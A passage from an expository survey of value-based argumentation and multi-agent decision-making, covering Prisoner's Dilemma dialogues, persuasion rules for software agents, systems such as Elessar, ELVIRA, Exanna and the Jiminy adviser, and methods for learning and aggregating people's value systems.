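In the main example, White and Black discuss what to do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One might be advising the other, or they might be a team choosing a single move, but they are not playing against each other. White favours defection and opens by counting only the player's own money, which makes defection better however likely the other player is to cooperate. Black objects that the other player's payoff matters too, and gives it half the weight of the player's own. The crossover calculation from the earlier section shows that cooperation is then better if the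 other player's chance of cooperating is below 0.67.

White has four possible replies, and most of them depend on who is persuading whom:

| White's reply | Effect on the calculation | If White is persuading Black | If Black is persuading White | If they are deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no reason to care about the other's payoff | Defection is always better | Useless, since Black already cares | Decisive | Black must argue that the payoff deserves some weight |
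| Cooperating with a defector would hurt the player's self-esteem (weight 1) | Defection is at least as good at every probability | Black can refuse to count it | White can count it | White must argue that it deserves weight |
| The other's payoff deserves at most a quarter of the weight | Defection is at least as good at every probability | Black can keep to a half | White can insist on a quarter | They may compromise |
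| The other player is likely to cooperate | The weights stay the same, but cooperation loses its advantage above 0.67 | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon think that White should usually dispute the size of the weight, because this reveals how little the other player's payoff could count before Black's argument failed. Even a compromise helps White. If he proposes 0.2 and they split the difference at 0.35, the crossover falls to about 0.30, so he needs to show only that the other player is more than 30 per cent likely to cooperate.

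In the version of the dialogue that Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow to the end, White tries to persuade Black to lower her weight from a half to a quarter. He argues that with a weight of a half, she would be happy to cooperate while the other player defected. He is right, because at a half the other player's gain would outweigh her loss, while at a quarter the two would cancel out. White hopes she will find this consequence of her weight absurd and lower it, so he doesn't appeal to a more important value.

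Black may not think this absurd, since a parent might gladly lose a little so that a child gains a lot. She keeps the weight at a half and adds guilt, also with a weight of a half, which makes cooperation at least as good as defection at every probability. White has lost, because Black chooses the weights. If Black did not have the final say, she could still make the weaker point that cooperating does no harm, because its expected utility is always above zero even without guilt.

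If White had argued that the other player was likely to cooperate, Black could have answered that defection was more likely, since game theory recommends it. Black would then be defending cooperation on the grounds that the other player will probably defect, a strange effect of these payoffs that the earlier section described.

### Who has the last word

A persuader wants the listener to do something, and the listener will decide by her own values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon take this rule from *Agreeing to Differ* (2002), Bench-Capon's paper on persuasion between parties with different values. White can end the argument by saying that there is no reason to care about the other player's payoff when Black is trying to persuade him, but saying so won't help him persuade her. If the mother in the household wants the father to order salmon for himself, she would do better to tell him that it is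 half price than that it is good for his heart.

In deliberation, neither party's ranking has this authority. *Distinctive Features of Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013) examines this contrast. In the 2018 example, if White and Black are deliberating and he dismisses the other player's payoff, they must pause for a persuasion dialogue in which she tries to convince him that it deserves some weight.

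This probably doesn't solve the problem. White is the listener in the inner dialogue, so he decides his own weights. If he won't change them, the two return to the deliberation with the same disagreement. They can give reasons for their rankings, and Atkinson and Wyner describe a framework by Sanjay Modgil that represents such reasons as arguments that attack other attacks. In the insulin dispute, for instance, someone could argue that property should never outweigh life, and someone else could attack that argument. This gives the parties more to discuss, but they may still disagree.

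The rules also do not limit how many values the parties can bring in. After Black adds guilt, White could add self-esteem with a weight of 1, which would make the two actions equally good at every probability. With a weight of 1.5, defection would be better unless the other player was certain to cooperate. Black could respond by giving guilt more weight, and so on. In persuasion, the listener can stop this by saying which values she cares about. A group that deliberates needs some other way to stop that does not depend on the arguments themselves, such as a vote or a chair with a casting vote.

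### Choosing arguments for a particular listener

If the listener's values are the ones that count, a persuader needs to know them. Atkinson and Wyner trace this idea to Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who observed that people justify their views by appealing to their audience's values and opinions. Floriana Grasso and colleagues applied it to advice on healthy eating. Tom van der Weide and colleagues worked on using several criteria to select arguments in persuasion dialogues. His thesis combines argumentation, decision theory and values in a formal dialogue framework for supporting complex decisions.

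In *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, Black and Atkinson (2011) give exact rules for a deliberation between two software agents, building on a system they published in 2009. The agents share a goal and have already settled the facts relevant to their decision. Each has its own strict ranking of values. An argument consists of an action, the goal, a value, and a plus or minus sign showing whether the action promotes or demotes that value.

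Arguments against an action attack arguments for it. Arguments for different actions attack each other, as do arguments for the same action that appeal to different values. Each agent uses its own ranking of values to work out which attacks succeed, much as an audience does in a value-based argumentation framework. The difference is that when two arguments with the same value attack each other, neither defeats the other. An action is agreeable to an agent if at least one argument for it survives. Black and Atkinson prove that all an agent's surviving arguments for actions appeal to the same value, which they call the agent's winning value. It may not be the agent's highest-ranked value, because arguments against actions may have defeated all the arguments for actions that appealed to that value.

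The agents take turns, and each chooses the first of these moves that is available:

1. Agree to an action that the other agent has proposed and that it finds agreeable.
2. Give an argument for an action that it finds agreeable.
3. Give an argument against an action that it does not find agreeable.
4. Ask to close the dialogue.

The dialogue succeeds when both agents agree to the same action in consecutive moves and fails when both ask to close it. It always ends because each agent has a limited number of arguments, neither agent may repeat an argument, and if one agent agrees to an action and the other ignores this, the first must give a new argument before agreeing to that action again. If the dialogue succeeds, both agents find the action agreeable given the arguments they know at that point.

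Suppose the mother and father each have such an agent, and they need to choose a dinner. The mother's agent ranks health above cost and considers both salmon and soup healthy. The father's ranks cost above health and knows that soup is cheap. Her agent opens the dialogue, and his argues that soup is cheap. Hers then agrees to soup, and so does his. Neither agent has changed its ranking, and the father's agent never learns that hers accepted soup because it is healthy.

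An agent in Black and Atkinson's system often has several arguments to choose from. It estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely each value is to be the listener's winning value, and picks an argument whose value has the highest estimate. If the father's agent also knew that soup was healthy, and believed that health mattered most to the mother's agent, it would mention health first. An agent could start by giving every value 0.5, or use what it had learned from earlier dialogues. Black and Atkinson suggest that agents in highly cooperative settings could start by assuming that others share their ranking, but as mentioned earlier, agents that do this tend to fare badly.

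### What the agents leave unsaid

Black and Atkinson assume that the agents do not mislead one another, but these rules still let an agent withhold something important. Suppose the father's agent also knows that the soup is very salty, which is a health argument against choosing it. The agent ranks cost above health, so it still finds soup agreeable. Since it argues only against actions it doesn't find agreeable, it never mentions the salt, and the mother's agent agrees to soup. If the mother's agent had known, it would have rejected the soup and held out for salmon.

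The agents can also miss an agreement. Suppose instead that the mother's agent doesn't consider soup healthy, and that there is also an omelette. Her agent knows that the omelette is cheap and his knows that it is healthy, so each has the argument that would convince the other. But hers prefers salmon because it is healthy, and his prefers soup because it is cheap, so neither finds the omelette agreeable or mentions it. They argue for salmon and soup, then close the dialogue without a decision.

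A much simpler procedure would avoid both results. If the agents first shared everything they knew about each dish, and each then listed the dishes it could accept, they would reject the salty soup and find the omelette. Sharing everything takes more communication, and the parties may have good reasons for keeping some information private. Still, the example shows why proving that a dialogue will end in something both agents accept is not enough to show that arguing is worthwhile. A fair test would compare the results of arguing with those of a simpler procedure on the same problems.

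### Misstated values and agreements for different reasons

Agents may also misstate their values. PARMA cannot prevent this, since an agent's commitments need not match its beliefs. Atkinson and colleagues found that their program could check only whether a move was legal, because it had no access to what the players thought.

The effect of misstating one's values depends on who makes the final decision. A listener who misstates her values to a persuader mostly harms herself, since she will hear arguments suited to someone else's values. In a deliberation that ends in compromise, she may gain. If Black honestly gives the other player's payoff a weight of 0.5 and White proposes 0.2, the midpoint is 0.35. If they settle on that weight, cooperation is better only when the other player's chance of cooperating is below about 0.30. If Black claims 0.8 instead, the midpoint is 0.5, her honest weight,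 and the limit rises to 0.67, as if White's proposal had not counted.

Public commitments are a partial defence. Someone who really gave another person's money a weight of 0.8 would give up £3 so that the other could have £4, because that £4 would be worth £3.20 to her. White can ask Black whether she would make that trade, and if they deal with each other often, he can see whether she does. Such commitments are less useful between strangers who meet once.

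Even if both parties are honest, they may agree on an action without agreeing on any value, as the two agents did over soup. Atkinson and colleagues point out that people often encourage this by leaving out their reasons. Their example is the 2003 argument that "we should invade Iraq to depose Saddam". Because no value was stated, listeners could support the invasion for reasons of their own. But an opponent who replied that Saddam had no weapons of mass destruction might be attacking a reason the speaker had never held. PARMA's questions about missing parts of a position are meant for such cases.

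Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept this kind of agreement because they think it is not always possible, or even desirable, to reconcile people's values. For a single dinner, they are surely right. The difference in reasons matters more when the parties will have to rely on those reasons later. One of PARMA's fifteen attacks accepts the proposed action but disputes the reason for it, and Atkinson and colleagues included it partly because courts treat the reasons for past decisions as precedents. The household could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the price of lentils doubles, the father's agent will try to drop the soup, but the mother's agent will have no reason to change because it never accepted the soup for its price.

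## Agents that answer to several people at once

Arguing takes time, and everyone concerned has to take part or send an agent. Some decisions don't allow for this. If the daughter in the household photographs a family dinner and asks her phone to post the picture, the phone could decide in a second who should see it. But the picture also shows her parents, who may not know she took it. Several research groups have designed agents for such decisions. A single agent decides, as the meal robot does, but it has to consider other people's values as well as its user's.

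### Counting the values of everyone in the picture

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework in which an agent combines the value preferences of the users involved, then chooses an action by multicriteria decision-making, a family of methods for comparing options that do well by some standards and badly by others. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) points out that each agent still decides individually, so the users never have to adopt a common value system.

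Like the meal robot with two diners, such an agent may have to choose between the highest total and the best result for whoever comes off worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only pleasure and privacy matter. Posting the photo publicly scores 10 for pleasure and 0 for privacy, sharing it with relatives scores 5 and 4, and keeping it private scores 0 and 10. The daughter divides her concern between pleasure and privacy 80 to 20, the father 70 to 30 and the mother 10 to 90. Weighting the scores gives these results:

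| Option | Daughter | Father | Mother | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post publicly | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | **16.0** | 1.0 |
| Share with relatives | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 13.6 | **4.1** |
| Keep private | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 |

Posting publicly has the highest total but gives the mother almost nothing. Sharing with relatives leaves the worst-off person better off than the other options do, although it has the lowest total of the three.

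Ajmeri and colleagues tested for both concerns in simulations. They measured fairness in the sense of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how their worst-off members fare. They also measured how satisfied users were with their social experience. Elessar agents did better than the baseline agents on both measures, in societies that varied in size and in how closely members were connected. This is a stronger result than doing better on only one measure, because an agent can easily improve one by worsening the other, as in the photo example.

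Ajmeri and colleagues used a survey of people's values and attitudes to set up their simulations, so the simulated users' priorities have some basis in fact. But the respondents did not experience the consequences of the agents' decisions, and the results are now six years old. A simulation like this also favours agents that consider other people's values if it calculates satisfaction from those same values.

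Considering only the worst-off person can give odd results. In the photo example, this rule would favour an option that gave all three people 4.2 over sharing with relatives, although the mother would gain only 0.1 while the daughter would lose 0.6 and the father 0.5. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, acknowledge that a single ethical principle can be unintuitive and that several may conflict. Their method, PriENE, combines several principles to encourage agents to learn prosocial behaviour.

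ELVIRA, an agent by Mosca and Such (2021), is designed for photos and posts that concern several people. It considers the preferences and values of all the users affected and suggests what to do. Their values matter because a preference alone doesn't show what would satisfy someone. If the mother wants to keep the photo private, cropping her out would help if she dislikes pictures of herself, but not if she is worried about hurting friends she didn't invite.

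ELVIRA also justifies its suggestions. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes an explanation that covers what could happen if the agent followed the user's own preference, but gives the agent no way to withhold any relevant facts. The daughter can therefore dispute the agent's reasons, but the explanation may violate someone else's privacy. Suppose her father had told his employer that he was too ill to work that evening. To explain why it would not post the photo publicly, the agent would have to tell the daughter what he had said.

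### Giving reasons for breaking a norm

Tzeng and colleagues designed another framework, Exanna, whose agents explain their actions, especially when they depart from a norm, and choose which reasons to disclose. In the running example, Alice wears a mask at the office, but Bella does not, because the office is safe and masks give her eczema. Both women care about health, so Bella mentions only that the office is safe, and Alice accepts this.

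An Exanna agent uses a learning method called XCS to learn rules such as "if there is no infection risk and I am with a colleague, do not wear a mask". XCS makes new rules by adding conditions to old ones or removing them, and it favors general rules if they also predict rewards more accurately. To justify an action, the agent collects the rules that support it and deletes any private fact that has no bearing on its own values or the observer's. The observer adds the remaining facts to its beliefs and works out what it would have done. It accepts the reasons if it would have done the same. The observer's response then becomes part of the first agent's reward.

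The facts an agent deletes depend on how somebody has labelled them. Eczema is a health problem, so an agent that filed it under health would tell Alice about it. Bella's agent can leave it out only by recording it as a preference for not wearing a mask, which comes under freedom. Tzeng and colleagues suggest building an ontology, a structured list of concepts and their relations, in future work to link facts to values.

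Tzeng and colleagues tested Exanna in a simulated pandemic with 200 agents, who moved among five homes, five offices, five parties, a park and a hospital. At each step, an agent went to one place and had a 50 per cent chance of meeting another agent there. Half the agents cared only about health and half only about freedom, which here means acting on one's own preference about masks. The simulations compared three societies. Agents disclosed everything they knew about their situation in the Share-All society, their full decision rules in the Share-Rules society, and edited versions of their rules in the Exanna society. Each simulation ran ten times, for 30,000 steps.

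An agent's payoff depended on the place, its own value and the feedback it got from observers. In the hospital, for example, wearing a mask was worth 0.5 and going without one was worth −0.5. For an agent that valued freedom, following its preference was worth 1 and going against it was worth −1. If these payoffs add up, a freedom-valuing agent that disliked masks would get 0.5 for going without one in the hospital and −0.5 for wearing one, before any feedback. It would wear a mask only if the feedback favoured doing so by more than 1 point.

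| Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rationales that observers accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience, an agent's total payoff (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information that agents kept back | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from the agent's own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Tzeng and colleagues describe the improvements in acceptance and social experience as large. They are large compared with the small variation between runs, but observers accepted only two more rationales per hundred. The paper gives the same two effect sizes, 1.80 and 3.11 standard deviations, for both measures, which looks like a copying error. Judging by the rounded figures, the effect sizes for acceptance should be about 1 and 2. The gain in privacy mostly follows from the design, because only Exanna agents could delete private facts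 from their reasons.

It is less clear why agents that disclosed less got a better response. Tzeng and colleagues report that Exanna agents initially received more disapproval than agents in the other societies, but soon learned to act against their own goals. They may have got a better response because they gave in more often, and not because their edited reasons were more persuasive. However, the difference in how far they departed from their goals is small, and statistically significant only in comparison with Share-Rules. Tzeng and colleagues count a rule as a norm when at least 90 per cent of agents follow it. One of the norms that emerged only in the Exanna society was to wear a mask in the hospital when with a colleague who values freedom.

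The simulation also leaves out the usual reason for a mask norm, which is to protect other people. In its payoff tables, an agent's feeling of safety depends on the infection risk and on its own mask, but not on whether the other person is wearing one. The person who might be infected can only disapprove. Agents can also tell whether someone values health or freedom, which would be hard with a stranger in a hospital. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge this last simplification and note that real situations may involve more than two values.

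### A smart home that detects marijuana

An Exanna agent explains itself to whoever is watching. A device in someone's home may also have to satisfy its manufacturer and the law, though neither is present. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose to represent each of these stakeholders by an "avatar" inside the device. The avatars form a moral council, like Jiminy Cricket advising Pinocchio. Each stakeholder supplies its norms in advance, along with the values behind them. Liao and colleagues don't want the council to decide by majority vote or always put the law first.

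In their example, a smart home that monitors air quality detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possessing it is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents or alert the police. It has norms from the family, the manufacturer and the law, and combines them with what its sensors detect to produce five arguments:

| Source | Argument | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the home should alert the parents, and once they know, it should not alert the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
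| Law | It is illegal for a minor to smoke marijuana, so the home should alert the police | Health, legality |
| Manufacturer | The company should do good to its customers, so it should not report them to the police unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy |
| Child | If the marijuana is for a medical purpose, it does not follow that smoking it is illegal | None |
| Sensors | The child is smoking for recreation | None |

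The sensor evidence defeats the child's argument. The law's argument conflicts with those of the parents and the manufacturer, which leaves two preferred extensions, the largest sets of arguments that the home could accept together. Both contain the sensor evidence, but one adds the law's argument and the other adds the parents' and the manufacturer's. If the marijuana had been medicine, the child's argument would have defeated the law's, and the home could have decided without ranking any values not to call the police.

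To choose between the two sets, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of the values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. They then compare the sets in two ways. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high. The law's set has legality, the highest value, so the home calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other has some value that ranks no higher than anything in the first. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie.

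When the ranking is complete, as it is here, the democratic principle compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle compares only the lowest. The parents and the manufacturer appeal to responsibility, privacy, autonomy and the good of consumers, but under the democratic principle these four values together cannot outweigh legality. If privacy ranked above legality, the home would not call the police. What happens to the teenager therefore depends on the ranking, which Liao and colleagues take as given.

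### Ranking stakeholders instead of values

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer assume a ranking of values, because the stakeholders may not agree on one. They do not attach values to the norms at all. If all the stakeholders' norms recommend the same action, the adviser recommends it too. For example, if a smart building that manages a hospital detects ordinary smoke, everyone may want it to sound the fire alarm. When the norms disagree, the adviser tries up to four steps:

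1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend on their own.
2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph and finds which ones can stand together.
3. It combines the norms, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the circumstances.

Liao and colleagues consider a smart speaker in Norway that picks up information about a serious danger to society. Legal norms require the speaker to comply with the law, and companies that do business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The household wants data-collecting devices to protect its privacy but also to report serious dangers. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when the speaker detects a danger. It also specifies that a company on the Norwegian register counts as doing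 business in Norway.

| Step | Possible recommendations |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | Law: comply with the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| All arguments together | Collect data without permission and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| All norms together | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger, or collect data without permission and report the danger, or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
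| Priority rules | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger |

The third step makes matters worse by giving the speaker three options instead of two. The manufacturer's definition combines with the law's norm about companies in Norway to produce a new argument for complying with the GDPR. In a variation, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect users' privacy. Combining the norms then resolves the conflict without any priority rules, and the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger.

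In the original case, the priority rules put the law above the manufacturer whenever a device collects user data. They put the law above the household when there is a serious danger, and below it otherwise. The law's norms don't cover reporting dangers, so that part of the recommendation comes from the household. The household's wish for privacy was an obstacle to reporting until the law overrode it.

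Under this recommendation, the speaker oddly complies with the GDPR, which exists to protect personal data, but does not protect its users' privacy. This is possible because Liao and colleagues list protecting privacy as incompatible with complying with the law but not with complying with the GDPR. As in the insulin dispute, a modeller's decision about which claims conflict can matter as much as the ranking.

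People may also disagree about whether a priority rule applies, for example because only some of them consider a situation life-threatening. Liao and colleagues therefore add a condition that prevents a stakeholder from gaining priority based only on its own opinion. But they assume that the rules already exist, and say only that where the rules come from depends on the application. If the rules do not settle a conflict, the adviser could leave the choice to the device or pick some of the recommendations that do not conflict.

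Working through all four steps may take too long for a self-driving car, because the number of possible sets of arguments can grow exponentially. Liao and colleagues suggest that the car could use the best recommendation available when time runs out. In more sensitive applications, the stakeholders might prefer to stop at the earliest step that resolves the conflict, so that the adviser favours one of them only when necessary.

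### Who loses and what they can do about it

These designs differ in whose values they use, who loses out when values conflict, and what can be done about it:

| System | Who supplies the values or norms | Who loses in a conflict | Can anyone contest the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | The users involved | Anyone whose values the chosen action serves badly | The agents give no reasons to contest |
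| ELVIRA | The users whom a photo or post affects | Users whose preferences it does not follow | Users get an explanation that they can dispute |
| Exanna | The agent that acts and the one that observes it | The acting agent, if it gives up its own goal or meets disapproval | The observer can reject the reasons and respond with a sanction |
| Jiminy | Stakeholders, in advance | In 2018, those who appeal to lower-ranked values; in 2023, those with lower priority | Stakeholders can examine each other's norms and the explanation |

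Of the four, only Exanna's agent learns from objections. An observer's disapproval lowers the agent's reward, so the agent may behave differently next time. But only the observer can object. If two agents that value freedom meet, neither will mention the infection risk to the other, even if someone nearby would want to know.

The Jiminy adviser can explain its decisions more precisely. It can tell the household that the speaker did not protect the household's privacy because the law takes priority when there is a serious danger. The household then knows which rule to challenge. Each stakeholder's norms are public, so the other stakeholders can scrutinise them too. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which deals with making agents that learn from rewards follow norms, also suggests that argumentation may make a decision easier to explain, because it gives a sense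 of what caused the decision. Neither explanation nor scrutiny helps a family whose speaker has already contacted the authorities. Stakeholders have to foresee sensitive situations, and if they miss one, somebody must amend the norms afterwards.

Having a stakeholder to represent you also doesn't guarantee much influence. In the marijuana example, the teenager supplies one argument, which fails, and has no say in how the values are ranked. Even one person may want different things in different roles. Liao and colleagues mention research which found that people, as pedestrians, would want a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians, but would prefer not to buy such a car. An avatar for pedestrians and another for passengers could therefore disagree even if both accurately represented the same person.

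Liao and colleagues support their design with worked examples and mathematical proofs. These show that the procedure is coherent, but they don't show whether a family would accept its decisions. A successor called Dialogue Jiminy may provide some practical evidence. According to the University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, the project runs from 2025 to 2028 and will use case studies to estimate the effects of giving agents such a system.

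In Dialogue Jiminy, the avatars will settle dilemmas through persuasion dialogue, and each will have full control over how it uses its stakeholder's norms. The project's work plan, the University of Luxembourg's *Organization*, also includes using language models to extract norms and generate explanations. Letting avatars choose their arguments may represent stakeholders better than a fixed calculation does, but it lets them leave things out, as the father's agent did with the salty soup. The researchers plan to study how avatars might argue strategically.

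## Learning and combining the values of many people

The agents described so far rely on people to state their values, such as a programmer who marks plans with numbers or a family that supplies norms. This can work for a small household, but a town choosing an energy policy has too many people for a designer to question each of them at length, and many would struggle to express how much nature matters to them as a number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues follow Enrico Liscio and colleagues in dividing the problem into three tasks: identifying which values matter to a decision, estimating each person's value system, and combining the results. Researchers can estimate value systems from what people do or choose instead of what they say about their values.

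### Learning one agent's values from its behaviour

A program that learns an agent's values has to work out what each value means in practice and how much weight the agent gives it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the practical meaning of a value its grounding. In their example, a driver can take a short, congested route through a city or a slightly slower motorway that uses much less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2 (scores closer to zero are better). If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is less efficient.

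If her two weights add up to 1, her choice shows only that efficiency has a weight below about 0.73. Efficiency could still have the larger weight, so an observer who concludes that she puts sustainability first might be wrong. The observer would need to see more choices to narrow this range, and would also need the scores themselves.

To learn the scores, the method uses comparisons of two routes by one value at a time, each with a number for how much better one route is. If the routes score a and b, the number for the first is

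y = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

so 0.5 means a tie and a number close to 1 means a clear win. For sustainability, the city route gets 0.31 against the motorway. A neural network then looks for scores that reproduce these numbers. The size of the difference matters because a simple ranking would show that the motorway saves fuel, but not whether it saves enough to make up for the lost time.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from an agent's behaviour by looking for rewards that would explain it. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and works out how often an agent with those weights would use each road. It compares this with how often the real agent uses each road, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

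Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters and drivers. The firefighters weigh professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. The drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency as they cross a network of 714 road segments adapted from a map of Shanghai. For each value, the algorithm learned from 10,000 comparisons in the firefighting case and 7,000 in the driving case. The learned meanings, combined with the agents' true weights, ranked at least 98.7 per cent of test pairs correctly for firefighters and all of them for drivers. The weights were harder to recover, as these examples show:

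| Simulated agent | True weights | Learned weights | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| Driver | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Driver | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The last driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the algorithm assigns a weight of 0.148 to it. In this network, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The error does little harm when choosing routes for her. It matters more when combining her weights with other people's, because the group's total would then include a concern she doesn't have. Her learned weights might also predict her choices badly if she bought an electric car and the link between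 time and fuel changed.

These results are a better test of the mathematics than of its use on people. The simulated agents combine their values by a weighted sum, exactly as the method assumes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the comparisons from the true scores, whereas human judges would make mistakes. They also had the algorithm learn the weights from the agents' actual decision rules, instead of from a limited sample of their behaviour.

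### From one agent to a society

A single set of value weights for a whole society is easy to use but may suit few of its members, while a separate set for each person suits everyone but doesn't summarise the society's values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, instead sort people into groups, each with its own weights. They assume that everyone means the same thing by each value.

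They judge a set of groups by two measures. Representativeness is the share of each person's choices that the weights of their group predict, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups would disagree about a choice. The overall score is

conciseness / (1 − representativeness),

which rewards groups that fit their members and differ from one another. The algorithm assigns each person to the weights that best predict their choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats. It also makes random changes, such as adding or removing a group, to avoid settling too early on a poor division.

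The data came from 388 rail travellers in Switzerland. Each made nine choices between two trips that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. With three groups, they found the following, averaged over ten runs:

| Group | Travellers | Main weights | Choices predicted | Purpose of trip |
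|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% business, against 9% overall |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% business |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% | 16% shopping, against 8% overall |

The three groups together predicted 84.5 per cent of choices, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single set of weights and 81.5 per cent for two groups. The overall score was best with two groups, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because the improvement in prediction was more noticeable. The algorithm itself couldn't settle the matter. They ran it with limits of between two and twelve groups, and it always used as many as they allowed. (The paper gives the conciseness of the three groups as both 42.9 and 46.1 per cent. Only the lower figure fits its overall score of 2.77.)

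The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, so the concentration of business trips in one group and shopping trips in another suggests that the groups reflect a real difference. That difference may come from the purpose of the trip rather than from lasting differences between people, because all nine of a traveller's choices had the same purpose. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for a cheap ticket on a shopping trip. Schwartz's values are supposed to hold across situations, so a better test would follow the same people on different kinds of trip.

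The meaning of comfort is also less certain than the weights suggest. The travellers never said which trips they found comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a trip as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where a trip was better in only one of these ways, they left the ranking to be learned by the algorithm. With a single group, the algorithm put nearly all the weight on comfort, and they suspect that this freedom contributed to the result. Their suspicion is supported by a fall in the share of choices predicted, from 80.7 to 75.0 per cent, when they fixed the meanings of the values before learning the weights. "Comfort" therefore seems to include some other factors that helped to explain the choices.

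A model that did not use the meanings of the values predicted 96.4 per cent of choices, about 12 percentage points more than the model with three groups. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for an explanation in terms of three values, although a railway might accept the loss if it wants to know why people choose a train as well as which one they will choose. The method is also limited by its assumption that everyone understands each value in the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true in a multicultural society, and where it is not, the method will treat differences in meaning as differences in the weight people give to each value.

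### Finding the closest group value system

A town can have only one energy policy, however many groups its residents fall into. Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues introduced a way to compute a single value system for a group in 2022, and developed it in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*. It chooses the value system that is closest to those of the members. For the weight of a single value, the group chooses the x that minimises

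Dₚ(x) = (Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where xᵢ is member i's weight for the value and wᵢ is that member's influence. With several values, the sum covers all of them. The number p, which is at least 1, controls how much large disagreements count. Suppose three people with equal influence give a value weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9:

| p | Group's weight | Total distance from members | Largest distance from a member |
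|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (the median) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 (the mean) | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| ∞ | 0.55 (the midpoint) | 0.95 | 0.35 |

When p is 1, the group's weight stays at 0.3 because any increase would take it further from two people and closer to only one. The result would be the same if the third person's weight were 0.4 instead of 0.9. When p is 2, the method squares the distances before adding them, so the person at 0.9 has more influence and the result rises to the mean. When p is 3, the result is about 0.52. As p grows without limit, only the largest distance counts, and the result is halfway between the two extremes.

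Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, after Jeremy Bentham, because it minimises the total distance and so favours the majority. They call p = ∞ egalitarian, after Rawls, because it minimises the distance between the result and the person furthest from it. Intermediate values of p trade one aim against the other. The results can differ widely in a large group. If 99 people give a value a weight of 0.3 and one gives it 0.9, the result is the median, 0.3, at p = 1, the mean, 0.306, at p = 2, and the midpoint, 0.6, at p = ∞. Giving the majority more influence wouldn't change the result at p = ∞, because the wᵢ then drop out of the formula.

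A second example in the paper uses survey data from 34 European countries. Lera-Leri and colleagues take the share of people who call religion important as a country's weight for religiosity, and give the rest to a value they call permissiveness. If the twelve countries whose weights they list were combined with equal influence, religiosity would get a weight of about 0.36 at p = 1, 0.40 at p = 2 and 0.58 at p = ∞. Ten of the twelve put permissiveness first, but at p = ∞ the group would put religiosity first because of one country, Georgia, whose weight for religiosity is 0.94.

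*A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) extends the method to combine several values of p in one consensus, whereas earlier attempts combined only 1 and ∞. Somebody still has to choose those values of p, and people who disagree about health or cost may well disagree about this choice too.

### An energy policy for a Dutch municipality

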